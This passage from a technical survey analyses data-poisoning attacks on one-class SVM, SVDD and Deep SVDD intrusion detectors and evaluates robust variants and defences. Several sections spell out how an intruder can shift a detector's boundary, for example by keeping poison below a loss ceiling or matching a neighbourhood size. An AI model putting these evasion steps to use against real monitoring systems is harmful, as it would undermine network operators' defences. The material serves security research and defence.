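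Kloft and Laskov argue that sending 5 to 20 per cent of the traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. But the server they recorded received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an intruder could have reached a share of 15.2 per cent by sending about 2,600 requests a day, fewer than two a minute. The need to send that share of the traffic therefore gives little protection to a small company with a quiet server.

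In a further experiment, the researchers looked for a workable false alarm limit. They mixed normal requests with attack points aimed at the WebDAV exploit, varied the share of attack points, and recorded the highest false alarm rate over 10,000 steps. They concluded that a limit of 0.5 per cent would not disrupt normal operation. A lower limit could keep retraining switched off almost permanently, and a higher one could let an attack go unnoticed.

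### SVDD with a fitted radius

Kloft and Laskov describe their detector as SVDD with an outlier fraction of ν = 1. This is right for the centre, which is the mean of the training data, but not for the radius. At ν = 1, any squared radius between zero and the smallest squared distance from the centre to a training point gives the same objective, so a fitted sphere would reject practically everything. Their detector uses the SVDD centre at ν = 1 and sets the radius separately, based on the false alarm rate.

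The radius is kept fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and because an automatic rule would give the intruder something else to poison. But a fixed radius also helps the intruder. The sphere always extends a full radius ahead of the mean, even where there is no training data, so each time the mean moves forward, the sphere accepts points it used to reject.

SVDD with a fitted radius and a lower ν responds quite differently to a point at its edge. Suppose first that it discards no points and keeps C constant. An accepted point has no slack, so adding it leaves the current sphere's objective unchanged. It cannot lower any other sphere's objective, so the current sphere remains the best. If the user keeps ν constant instead, C = 1/(νℓ) falls slightly as the training set grows, and lowering C never increases the radius.

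The earlier example of 99 points between −1 and 1, with ν = 0.095, shows the difference. Suppose the intruder adds 20 points, each at the current upper edge, and the detector retrains after each one.

| Detector | Accepted before | Accepted after 20 edge points |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the mean, radius fixed at 0.92 | −0.92 to 0.92 | −0.75 to 1.09 |
| SVDD with fitted radius | −0.92 to 0.92 | −0.90 to 0.92 |

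The intruder gains nothing against SVDD in this setting. Nelson and Joseph's logarithmic growth result and the linear growth result for average-out both depend on a centre at the mean and a fixed radius, so neither applies to SVDD.

A fitted sphere can still move if there are several features and the detector discards old points. Suppose there are two features and a hard boundary, and the intruder's points have replaced the entire memory. If half of them lie at each end of a chord 0.2 radii ahead of the old centre, the new circle has that chord as its diameter. Its radius is 0.98 times the old one, and it reaches 1.18 old radii from the old centre. With 1,000 points in memory, this takes 1,000 attack points, whereas the boundary of the detector centred on the mean moved the same distance after 180 under average-out. Any normal connections still in memory would limit how far the circle moves,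 since a hard boundary has to enclose them.

The limit of ε/(1 − ε) does not apply to SVDD either. It relies on every normal connection moving the centre back a little, but in SVDD the connections inside the boundary have zero weight and do not affect the centre. If the detector also trains on connections it has rejected, the relevant limit is the poison's maximum weight of ε/ν, as in the batch attack.

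When a detector with a fitted radius trains only on connections it has accepted, ν applies again at every retraining. If it rejects 2 per cent of its training points each time and replaces its memory with accepted connections, each new boundary cuts off another 2 per cent of what remains. After ten complete replacements, it would reject about 18 per cent of the original kind of traffic, even without an attack. Engineers can prevent this by letting rejected connections back into the training data, but that makes the batch attack possible again. They could also set ν close to zero after the first fit, but that would in effect restore the hard boundary.

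Kloft and Laskov's experiments don't show which of these choices is best, because their detector started from clean data and never used ν to fit a boundary. Their results on how much traffic an intruder needs apply to the centred quarter-sphere only if its radius stays fixed during retraining.

### Gradient attacks on support vector machines

For the detector centred on the mean, simple geometry gives the best attack point. In a support vector machine, moving one training point can change the weights of many others, so the best position is harder to find. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, developed a numerical method for ordinary two-class machines. They say that earlier work on poisoning attacks, such as Kloft and Laskov's, had covered only simple anomaly detection methods.

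Their attack copies a training example and gives the copy the wrong label. It calculates how the fitted boundary would shift if this point moved slightly, moves the point in the direction that most increases the error on a separate set of examples, and refits the machine. It repeats these steps until the error stops rising appreciably. The calculation works because the dual weights change smoothly as long as no point's weight switches between zero, an intermediate value and the maximum.

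Biggio and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, training each machine on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The attack assumed full knowledge of the training data, which the researchers considered generally unrealistic, though an intruder could use similar data instead.

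The method also works with nonlinear kernels and adjusts the attack point's actual features. Kloft and Laskov's ideal attack point is a position in the feature space that may not correspond to any real request.

The training points of a one-class SVM fall into the same three groups by weight, so a similar calculation should be possible. The intruder would aim to raise the score of the intended behaviour above the threshold. But the training data has no labels, so the intruder cannot start by falsifying one, as Biggio and colleagues did. A point well inside the one-class boundary has zero weight, so the gradient gives no direction for moving it. Biggio and colleagues describe the same problem in the two-class case, where an attack point that loses its weight stops making progress. Against a one-class SVM, the intruder would have to start at or beyond the boundary, and a detector that trains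 only on accepted connections would discard any point beyond it.

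## Robust variants that down-weight or drop suspected outliers

In a standard one-class SVM or SVDD, every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight. Many variants reverse this by giving suspected outliers less influence on the fit, or none.

| Approach | Effect on a suspected outlier | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slack | It can lie outside the boundary at no cost | Size of the allowance |
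| Trimming | It has no influence | Fraction of points to switch off |
| Loss with a ceiling | It has no influence once its slack passes the ceiling | Height of the ceiling |
| Weighting | Its maximum weight is lower | Rule that assigns the weights |
| Random projection | It may lie closer to the other points | Number of dimensions |

Most of these variants use the contaminated data itself to decide which points look suspicious. This works well for stray errors but less well for poisoned points, which can shift the fit until normal points look more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

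### An allowance based on distance from the mean

In the robust one-class SVM, each training point has a fixed amount of slack that grows with its distance from the mean of the data. Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher (2013), in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, choose w and ρ so as to

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − λDᵢ for every i.

Dᵢ is the squared distance of point i from the mean of the training points in the feature space, divided by the largest such distance. The user sets λ, which controls the amount of slack. The slack is fixed in advance and is not penalized, unlike the slack in an ordinary soft boundary.

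The dual problem is to

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + λ Σᵢ αᵢDᵢ

subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The new term penalizes weight on points far from the mean. But each weight is no longer limited to 1/(νℓ), so the ν-property no longer holds. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could in theory label every training point an outlier.

This can happen even with ordinary data, such as the earlier recording of 1,000 connections, which has four equally common kinds of normal traffic and 20 identical probes. Each normal connection has a Dᵢ of about 0.63, and each probe has a Dᵢ of 1. Once λ reaches about 0.67, the probes lose all their weight and score 0, while the normal connections score 0.25. This ranking is ideal, but the threshold ρ is 0.25 + 0.67 × 0.63, or about 0.67, so the detector rejects all 1,000 connections. The engineers could still rank connections by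 score, but they would need another way to set a threshold.

The ranking also depends on a reliable mean. If probes made up 20 per cent of the recording, they would be as far from the mean as each kind of normal traffic, and no value of λ could separate them. Above 20 per cent, the allowance would favour the probes. This limit is still a large improvement on an ordinary one-class SVM with ν = 0.10, which accepts the probes once they reach two per cent. It equals the cluster threshold of an ordinary one-class SVM at ν = 1, where every point counts equally, as in the mean.

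A Gaussian kernel prevents a single extreme point from moving the mean far from the normal data. Without a kernel, one point can do this. Suppose the training data consists of 99 normal values between −1 and 1, a poisoned value of 5, and a decoy at 1,000. The decoy moves the mean to about 10, so the poisoned value is closer to the mean than any normal value is.

### Switching points off

Amer and colleagues' second variant, the eta one-class SVM, trims the training data during the fit. It adapts a method that Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans developed for two-class support vector machines. Each point has a switch ηᵢ, which is 1 if the point counts and 0 if it does not. The problem is to

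minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ))

subject to ηᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i, and Σᵢ ηᵢ ≥ βℓ.

The user sets β, the minimum fraction of points the detector must keep. With 1,000 connections and β = 0.98, the detector can ignore up to 20 of them.

The parameter ν does not appear in this problem. The penalty per unit of slack is 1, which in the standard detector corresponds to allowing at most one outlier. The detector therefore fits an effectively hard boundary around the points it keeps, and β replaces ν as the control on the outlier fraction.

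Finding the best switches is difficult because the problem is not convex in the switches and the boundary together. Amer and colleagues describe a convex approximation, a semidefinite program, but consider it too expensive to compute. They use an alternating procedure instead:

1. Switch every point on.
2. Fit the boundary to the points that are on.
3. Rank all the points by slack, switch off the worst ones and switch on the rest.
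4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the switches stop changing.

After a hard fit, nearly every slack is zero, so ranking by slack would produce mostly ties. In practice, the ranking has to use the scores or distances.

Neither step can make the objective worse, so the procedure converges. But it may converge to a poor solution, because the first fit includes the outliers and the first ranking depends on that fit.

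The earlier example of 99 normal values between −1 and 1 and six poisoned values at 1.5 shows how this happens. Suppose an SVDD version of the procedure has to switch off six points. The first boundary runs from −1 to 1.5, so its centre is 0.25. The six poisoned points and the normal point at −1 are equally far from the centre, so the procedure has to pick six of these seven. If it picks at random, it has a one in seven chance of switching off exactly the poisoned points, which gives the ideal interval of −1 to 1.

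Otherwise the procedure drops the normal point at −1 and keeps one poisoned point. The next interval runs from −0.98 to 1.5, with its centre slightly further to the right. The point at −1 is now the farthest from the centre, so it stays dropped. The procedure can therefore drop only five of the six poisoned points, and the upper limit stays at 1.5. The interval from −1 to 1 is shorter and excludes the same number of points, but the procedure cannot reach it.

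### Results on four data sets

Amer and colleagues tested both variants on four data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The data sets were designed for classification, so the researchers treated some classes as outliers, such as malignant cases in the breast cancer data, and kept only a small sample of these outliers. They trained and tested the detectors on the same records.

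The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier ranks as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal record. The last column gives the best AUC among nine other methods, most of which use nearest neighbours or clustering.

| Data set | Records | Outliers | Standard one-class SVM | Robust | Eta | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
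| Ionosphere | 233 | 3.4% | 0.9878 | 0.9956 | 0.9972 | 0.9933 |
| Shuttle | 46,464 | 1.89% | 0.9936 | 0.9597 | 0.9941 | 0.9889 |
| Breast cancer | 367 | 2.72% | 0.9843 | 0.9734 | 0.9833 | 0.9922 |
| Satellite | 4,486 | 1.94% | 0.8602 | 0.8861 | 0.8544 | 0.9003 |

The eta version has the best result on two of the four data sets, and Amer and colleagues call it the most promising. Its average advantage over the standard detector is tiny, with a mean AUC of 0.957 compared with 0.956 for the standard detector and 0.954 for the robust version. Its largest gain is on the ionosphere data, which contains only about eight outliers and 225 normal records. These form 1,800 pairs of one outlier and one normal record, and the eta version ranks about 17 more of them correctly than the standard detector does.

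In their results on the satellite data, one clustering method reached 0.9002, higher than any of the three SVMs. This contradicts their statement that the SVM methods consistently outperform all the clustering methods.

The standard detector may have done so well because its ν was high. Between 39 and 46 per cent of the training points were support vectors. In large samples this fraction tends to be close to ν, so ν was probably far above the share of outliers. The outliers could then have had only a small part of the total weight, which left little of their influence for the robust versions to remove.

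The benefit in speed is much clearer. On the shuttle data, the standard detector had 21,374 support vectors and took 747 seconds, while the eta version had 8 and took 4 seconds. The eta version was slower on the two smallest data sets, but all of these runs took less than a tenth of a second.

The outliers in these tests were real records from other classes, not points placed to mislead a detector. The share of outliers in each data set was also fixed, so the tests do not measure how quickly each version fails as that share grows.

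### Separate settings for trimming and ν

The eta version replaces ν with a trimmed fraction. A related method keeps both. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, study a two-class machine that they call the robust (ν, μ)-SVM, where μ is the fraction of training points to drop and is smaller than ν. With yᵢ = ±1 as the label of point i and g(x) = f(x) + b as the machine's output, they

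minimize ½‖f‖² − (ν − μ)ρ + (1/ℓ) Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − yᵢg(xᵢ))

subject to ηᵢ ∈ {0, 1} for every i, and Σᵢ ηᵢ ≥ (1 − μ)ℓ.

An ordinary ν-support vector machine averages the error over the worst ν fraction of its training points. This version skips the worst μ fraction and averages over the rest of that ν fraction. With 1,000 points, ν = 0.10 and μ = 0.02, it ignores the worst 20 points and averages over the next 80.

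Kanamori and colleagues measure robustness by the breakdown point, which is the largest share of the data that an adversary can replace with arbitrary points without being able to make the fitted function grow beyond all limits. They prove that with a bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, the breakdown point equals μ if

μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ),

where r is the smaller class's share of the clean data.

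The condition comes from counting points. In the worst case, an adversary replaces a fraction μ of the data, all from the smaller class, and the machine then drops another μ of genuine points from the same class, leaving r − 2μ. Because each weight is capped, a class needs at least (ν − μ)/2 of the data for its weights to reach their required total. If fewer genuine points than that remain, the adversary's points, which can be anywhere, have to make up the difference. For example, when the smaller class makes up 30 per cent of the data and μ is 0.05, ν can be at most 0.45.

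To check the condition, Kanamori and colleagues replaced some of the points in a 200-point data set of two spirals with random outliers. They set μ to the true share of outliers and repeated the test 30 times for each pair of settings. When the settings violated the condition, the fitted function became very large and the test error was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

This theorem does not cover the one-class case, which has no smaller class. With a Gaussian kernel, boundedness would mean little in that case anyway, because the length of w never exceeds 1, even if every training point is poisoned.

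Boundedness is useful for SVDD without a kernel, and a short argument shows that trimming provides it. Suppose poison makes up at most a fraction μ < 1/2 of the data, and the detector finds the best points to drop. Let m = (ν − μ)ℓ be the remaining outlier budget, and let B be the minimum of the objective on clean data.

Dropping all the poisoned points is allowed and gives an objective of at most B, so the best solution's objective is also at most B. The best solution keeps more than half the data, and less than half is poisoned, so it keeps at least one genuine point. The objective is the mean of the m largest squared distances from the centre among the kept points, so none of these distances squared can exceed mB. The centre therefore lies within √(mB) of a genuine point, however far away the poisoned points are.

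In the earlier faulty-sensor example, a single reading of 100 among 99 normal values extended the accepted interval to 20.2 without trimming. Trimming with ν = 0.095 and μ = 0.01 drops that reading and restores the accepted interval of −0.92 to 0.92.

It deals less well with the 20 identical probes. Suppose the engineers set ν = 0.10 and μ = 0.02, which is exactly enough to drop the probes, and start from the standard fit. That fit gives the probes and all the normal connections the same score of 0.2, so ranking by score does not put the probes first. If the procedure drops 20 connections at random, it will usually remove one probe or none. Dropping them also lowers the budget for the remaining points from 100 to 80, so 16 probes are now enough for the detector to accept them as a fifth kind of traffic. The best solution drops all 20 probes, but an alternating procedure that starts from the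 standard fit is unlikely to find it.

Kanamori and colleagues use a similar procedure and say that finding the global optimum is hard. Their procedure always stops after a finite number of steps, because the objective never rises and the switches have a finite number of settings. But it guarantees only a local optimum, while the breakdown theorem concerns the global one.

The user also has to choose μ. In a one-class version, up to μℓ dropped points and (ν − μ)ℓ others could lie outside the boundary, so the total would be at most νℓ whatever the value of μ. On clean data, however, increasing μ means that training drops more of the most unusual normal connections, such as the quarterly backup.

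Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) report in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that an earlier method requires an estimate of the share of outliers, and that a wrong estimate significantly harms its performance, especially when there is no attack.

Kanamori and colleagues discuss a possible way to estimate μ, taken from a related method called robust outlier detection, which lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. When μ is too small, most switches end up at exactly 0 or 1, but when μ is large, they all fall below 1. The method's developers reported that this change occurs when μ equals the true share of outliers. Kanamori and colleagues find this plausible when there is a clear gap between the errors of outliers and those of normal points, but an intruder can avoid leaving such a gap.

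### A ceiling on the loss

Trimming fixes the number of points to drop. Another approach is to fix how badly a point must fit before it stops counting. The ramp loss rises with the slack as usual, but only up to a ceiling τ:

min(max(0, uᵢ), τ), where uᵢ = ρ − w·Φ(xᵢ).

A point's influence depends on how much its loss changes when the boundary moves. Once uᵢ exceeds τ, the loss is flat, so the point has no influence. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) explains that, in two-class machines, noisy examples then cannot affect the solution more than other misclassified points do.

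The ramp loss is not convex, but it is the difference of two convex functions:

max(0, uᵢ) − max(0, uᵢ − τ).

The concave-convex procedure makes use of this. It keeps the first part as it is and replaces the second with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, which leaves a convex problem. For a one-class SVM, the steps are:

1. Fit a standard one-class SVM.
2. List the points whose slack exceeds τ.
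3. Refit. For points not on the list, use the usual penalty max(0, uᵢ). For points on the list, use max(0, −uᵢ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops changing.

For listed points, the penalty is the usual penalty minus the linear term uᵢ. It is zero while a point stays outside the boundary and positive if the new boundary encloses the point again. *Self-tuned Visual Subclass Learning with Shared Samples An Incremental Approach* (2014) applies the same procedure to image recognition, with separate ceilings for positive and negative examples.

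The ν-property holds only in a weaker form. Each rejected point below the ceiling still has weight 1/(νℓ), so there can be at most νℓ of them. Points above the ceiling have no weight and do not count towards this limit, so the total number of rejected points can exceed νℓ.

The ceiling on each penalty also leaves the objective without a minimum. In the standard one-class SVM, the growing slack penalties stop ρ from rising too far. With the ceiling, the total penalty can never exceed τ/ν, while the −ρ term keeps falling as ρ rises. The procedure works only because it looks for a solution close to the standard fit. Two-class machines with the ramp loss avoid this by fixing the threshold, but *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) notes that their optimization problem still has no well-established dual, so it analyzes the ramp loss in the primal form.

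SVDD with a ceiling τ does have a minimum, but if τ is too low, the best sphere has zero radius and rejects almost everything. In the example with four kinds of traffic and ν = 0.10, this happens when τ is below about 0.075. A connection unlike all the others has a slack of about 0.5, so a ceiling between about 0.075 and 0.5 would remove its influence.

A ceiling in that range does not affect the probes. The standard SVDD accepts 20 identical probes, so they have no slack. If there were only 19, it would reject them, but their slack would be just 0.025, well below the ceiling, so they would keep their maximum weight. An intruder who knows τ can place poison outside the boundary but with slack below τ, so that it keeps its full influence.

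The ceiling can remove the wrong points. After the attack with six points at 1.5, the standard detector accepts all six and rejects four normal points at the other end. The most distant of these has a slack of about 0.2, so with a ceiling of 0.1 the procedure would start by discarding normal data.

Other variants use a loss that levels off gradually instead of stopping abruptly at a cap. Xing and Ji (2018), in *Robust one-class support vector machine with rescaled hinge loss function*, solve the resulting problem iteratively and attribute its robustness to how it weights points. A point with a large slack in one round gets a small weight in the next, because the loss curve is flatter at large slacks and the point therefore has less influence. Zheng, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Robust one-class classification with support vector data description*, similarly use a mixed exponential loss for SVDD.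 They argue that weighting every slack equally can harm a detector when the training data contains outliers or mislabelled examples.

*Robust Support Vector Data Description with Truncated Loss Function for Outliers Depression* (2024) develops three loss functions for SVDD that cap the penalty on each point, and a faster algorithm for fitting them. It reports better robustness than other SVDD models on synthetic and real data at several noise levels. Adding noise is a fair test of robustness to faulty sensors and clerical mistakes, but not to an attacker who knows the loss function and would choose points where the loss is still steep.

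### Weights from local density

The variants so far judge each point by its position relative to the fitted boundary or the mean. Weighted versions of SVDD assign each point a weight vᵢ before fitting and then

minimize R² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ vᵢξᵢ

under the usual constraints. Fuzzy versions use the same idea and call the weight a degree of membership in the normal class.

The weight changes the limit in the dual problem to αᵢ ≤ vᵢ/(νℓ). A rejected point has a dual weight of exactly vᵢ/(νℓ), so the ν-property now limits the total weight of the rejected points:

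Σ vᵢ over the rejected points ≤ νℓ.

With ν = 0.10, the detector could reject at most 100 of 1,000 connections if each rejected connection had a weight of 1, or at most 500 if each had a weight of 0.2.

Density-weighted SVDD estimates the density around each point from its k nearest neighbours and gives points in dense regions more weight, which pulls the boundary towards those regions (Hussein and Anwar, 2025, *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*). An isolated error gets a low weight, so leaving it outside the boundary adds only a small penalty.

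Density weighting gives a tight cluster of poisoned points a high weight. If k is 10, each of the 20 identical probes has at least ten neighbours at a distance of zero, so its neighbourhood is as dense as possible. Suppose that the weights average 1 and each probe has a weight of 2. Ten probes can then have the same combined dual weight as 20 did without density weighting, which is enough for the detector to accept them, so the attacker needs only half as many probes.

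The engineers could choose a k larger than any cluster they expect. If k were 50, each probe's fiftieth neighbour would be an unrelated normal connection, and the probes would get a low weight. But an intruder who knows k can send 51 copies of a probe, so that each one's fiftieth neighbour is another copy. A k of 50 also reduces the weight of every legitimate kind of traffic with fewer than 51 connections, which makes false alarms more likely.

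Hussein and Anwar also describe a method by Wang and Cha that bases the weights on Stahel-Donoho outlyingness instead. The method projects the data onto many directions and, in each one, divides a point's distance from the median by the typical distance from the median. The point's outlyingness is the largest of these ratios. Medians barely move when a small minority of points is extreme, so a dense group of poisoned points still looks unusual if the rest of the data forms a single cloud.

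Network traffic may form several separate clouds. In the example with four kinds of traffic, one direction separates web browsing from everything else. About three quarters of the connections lie at the same position along this direction, so the median is there and the typical distance from it is zero. The measure therefore rates web browsing as infinitely unusual, and it does the same for every other kind of traffic along the direction that separates that kind from the rest. It cannot distinguish the probes from normal activity that makes up a quarter of the data.

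A person's labels can add information that the recording lacks. Hussein and Anwar describe a method by Yin and colleagues that uses local density to help choose which points to label, so that fewer labels are needed. Labeling would help the engineers only if someone could recognize a probe on sight.

Hussein and Anwar list sensitivity to parameters and difficult optimization among the remaining problems for one-class SVMs and SVDD in general. Robust variants tend to make both worse. ν is already hard to set reliably without labels, and these variants also require choosing a trimmed fraction, a ceiling or a neighbourhood size.

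### Defences designed for an adversary

How well a defence against poisoning works depends on whether the attacker took it into account. Paudice and colleagues filtered outliers from the training data of two-class linear classifiers before fitting. They found that attacks designed to maximize damage, with no limit on how unusual the poisoned points could be, produced points that lay far from genuine data and were easy to filter out. Attacks that only changed labels did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect, so they did more harm once the filter was in place.

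Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues designed a one-class SVM variant for poisoned data in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines* (2018), and gave the full method and experiments in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks* (2019). The defence projects the data onto fewer dimensions in randomly chosen directions, in the hope that normal data will mask the poison. The randomness also makes it harder for an attacker to know exactly what the detector computes.

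A random projection can also push normal and abnormal data together, so the method draws many projections and keeps the one with the highest compactness score:

distance of the mean from the origin ÷ average distance of the points from the mean.

It then transforms the projected data with cosine functions that approximate a Gaussian kernel and trains a linear one-class SVM on the result. The ν-property still applies to this SVM. The compactness score is computed from the contaminated data, so poison close to the mean raises it, and the score does not distinguish a compact group of normal points from one that includes poison.

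In the attack model, the adversary knows the distribution of normal data but not the projection. They take some anomalies and move each one towards the mean of the normal data. If x is the anomaly and t is the mean, the poisoned point is

x + (1 − s)(t − x),

where s is the severity of the attack. At s = 0.3, the point has moved 70 per cent of the way to the mean, and at s = 0.6 it has moved 40 per cent. The poison made up 5 per cent of the training data in the one-class experiments.

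Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and pictures of house numbers (SVHN). For MNIST, the normal class was 9s and the anomalies were 8s. The researchers chose ν by a search on clean data and kept it fixed during the attacks.

| Data set | Reduction in missed anomalies under attack | Change in F-score on clean data |
|---|---|---|
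| MNIST | 24.87% | 2% lower |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.75% | 1% higher |
| SVHN | 7.25% | 8% higher |

The baseline is an ordinary one-class SVM on the original features, and the F-score combines missed anomalies and false alarms in one number. The abstract of the 2019 paper reports a smaller maximum gain in detection rates, 13.5 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence about poisoning than they seem, because the test anomalies in the attack experiments were disguised in the same way as the poison. When the researchers trained detectors on clean data and tested them on the disguised anomalies, the F-scores were at most 1 per cent higher than those of detectors trained on poisoned data. The poison therefore did very little damage for the defence to prevent, and most of the difficulty came from the disguise. The defence does seem to be better at recognizing disguised anomalies, which is useful.

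The theoretical support is weak too. Weerasinghe and colleagues prove that w is at most 3√r/2 longer without the attack than with it, where r is the number of dimensions after projection. They use this to argue that fewer dimensions limit the effect of an attack. But each coordinate of w in their proof is a weighted average of cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so w is never longer than √r. The bound therefore holds for any two data sets, however much damage an attack does. In a numerical check with 210 dimensions, they report a length of about 1,969, although √210 is about 14.5, so they must have scaled the weights differently there.

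In a further comparison, the researchers tested three kinds of attack and included Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector with the nearest-out rule. The projected one-class SVM missed the fewest anomalies under every attack. Without an attack, the centroid detector missed fewer on two of the three data sets, by a noticeable 7.91 per cent on MNIST and by 1.2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also treat the choice of dimensions as a game. The adversary chooses the severity of the attack and the detector's owner chooses how many dimensions to keep, each taking into account what the other may choose. For MNIST, the stable outcome is a severity of 0.3 with 20 per cent of the original dimensions kept. In a simulation of hidden radio users, where 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned and ν was 0.13, the stable outcome is a severity of 0.4 with 40 per cent kept.

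The adversary in this game can choose only how far to move the anomalies towards the mean. They cannot send many copies of one connection, find gaps left by the projection, or try to make the detector accept a particular behaviour later. They can send test samples to the trained detector, however, and an intruder who could do that for long enough might learn a good deal about the projection.

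## Deep versions and estimating the outlier fraction (2018–2026)

The robust variants change how much each training point counts but keep the kernel. This limits them because training time grows at least with the square of the number of training points, and someone has to design the features by hand. In *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network that learns its own features. Their method, Deep SVDD, keeps the sphere and ν.

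### A sphere in a learned feature space

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to lower an objective. Let φ(x; W) be the output of a network with weights W for a data point x. Kernel SVDD uses a fixed map into the feature space and optimises the centre, whereas Deep SVDD fixes the centre c and adjusts W until φ(x; W) is near c for most training points.

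The soft-boundary version chooses a radius R and weights W so as to

minimize R² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2)‖W‖².

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ controls how strongly the last term penalizes large weights. The other terms are the SVDD objective with C = 1/(νℓ).

A simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, averages all the squared distances:

minimize (1/ℓ) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

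Ruff and colleagues propose One-Class Deep SVDD for training data that is mostly normal. It is the soft-boundary version at ν = 1, where a radius of zero is optimal and every point counts equally. The user has no outlier fraction to set but needs a separate threshold, because the method produces no decision boundary (*An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, 2023). Both versions score a new point by its squared distance from the center c.

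Training the soft-boundary version takes three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it, and use the compressing half as the starting network.
2. Run the training data through this network once and fix c at the mean of the outputs.
3. Train the weights for five passes over the data with R fixed, then find the best R for the new outputs, and repeat.

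The best radius leaves a fraction ν of the points outside, as in the quarter-sphere detector. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) therefore describes R as the (1 − ν) quantile of the distances, recalculated at every iteration.

### Collapse to a constant

A learned map allows a useless solution that a fixed kernel rules out. If the network gives the output c for every input, all the distances are zero and the best radius is zero too. The objective is then as low as it can be, apart from the penalty on the weights, but the detector cannot distinguish anything from anything else. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that three design choices allow it:

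- **A centre that training can move.** A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, and the centre can move to that output.
- **Bias terms**, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. A layer can ignore its input and produce c from the constants alone.
- **Bounded activation functions**, which level off for large inputs. A unit on the flat part of such a function gives nearly the same output for every input and so acts as a bias term.

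Deep SVDD therefore keeps c fixed, away from the output of the all-zero network, and uses no bias terms or bounded activation functions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* argues that Deep SVDD can still collapse under certain conditions, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the prevention of collapse a recurring question for deep one-class methods.

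### Results on clean images

Ruff and colleagues compared the two objectives on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal, trained only on images from that class, and tested on all ten. For the soft boundary, they tried ν = 0.01 and ν = 0.1 and reported the better result. The table gives the AUC in per cent, averaged over the ten classes, where guessing would score 50.

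| Data set | Kernel one-class SVM | Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | One-Class Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

The simpler objective did better on all ten digits and on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but neither deep version improved on the kernel detector's average on CIFAR-10. Ruff and colleagues suggest that the simpler objective may have done better because the training data contained no anomalies. That is plausible, but the absence of anomalies also means that the comparison did not test ν in the situation it was meant for.

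### The ν-property with a learned map

Ruff and colleagues prove that at most a fraction ν of the training points can lie outside the soft boundary. Their proof treats the network as fixed and varies only the radius, so the bound holds for any network, however bad. A collapsed network, which maps every point to the centre, satisfies the bound because every point lies on a sphere of radius zero. The bound can also hold for a network that maps 20 attacks onto the centre and leaves 20 legitimate connections outside the boundary.

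The kernel detector also limits how much weight poison can have, to ε/ν, and with a Gaussian kernel this limits what the poison can directly add to any score. Deep SVDD has only part of this protection. In each training step, the soft-boundary objective pulls the output of every outside point towards the centre with a strength of

(2/(νℓ)) × the point's distance from the centre,

and it does not pull the inside points at all. The factor 1/(νℓ) is the same as before. But a pull on one connection changes the network's weights, which changes the outputs for other connections too, and nothing in the ν-property limits that change.

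In an example with 1,000 connections, 20 are attacks at a distance of 3 from the centre and 980 are normal connections at a distance of 1. With ν = 0.02, the best sphere leaves only the attacks outside, so apart from the penalty on large weights, training only pulls the attacks towards the centre. The One-Class objective pulls on every point in proportion to its distance, so the attacks account for 60/1,040 of the total pull, or about 6 per cent.

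Setting ν to the contamination fraction can therefore give all the influence to attacks outside the boundary, as in the kernel detector. By this reasoning, the version meant for clean data might handle contamination better than a soft boundary with a low ν.

### Accuracy as contamination rises

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), by Ruff and several of the same colleagues, introduces Deep SAD, which extends One-Class Deep SVDD with a small number of labeled examples. Deep SAD penalizes a labeled normal example by its squared distance from the centre, as in One-Class Deep SVDD, and a labeled anomaly by the inverse of that squared distance, which pushes the anomaly away from the centre. The paper also includes experiments on contaminated data.

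The researchers again treated each class in turn as normal, but this time mixed in unlabeled images from the other nine classes. Deep SAD also had labels for 5 per cent of its training data, and the labeled anomalies came from only one of the nine classes. The table gives the average AUC in per cent over 90 experiments. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Data set | Contamination | Kernel one-class SVM | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD |
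|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 96.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
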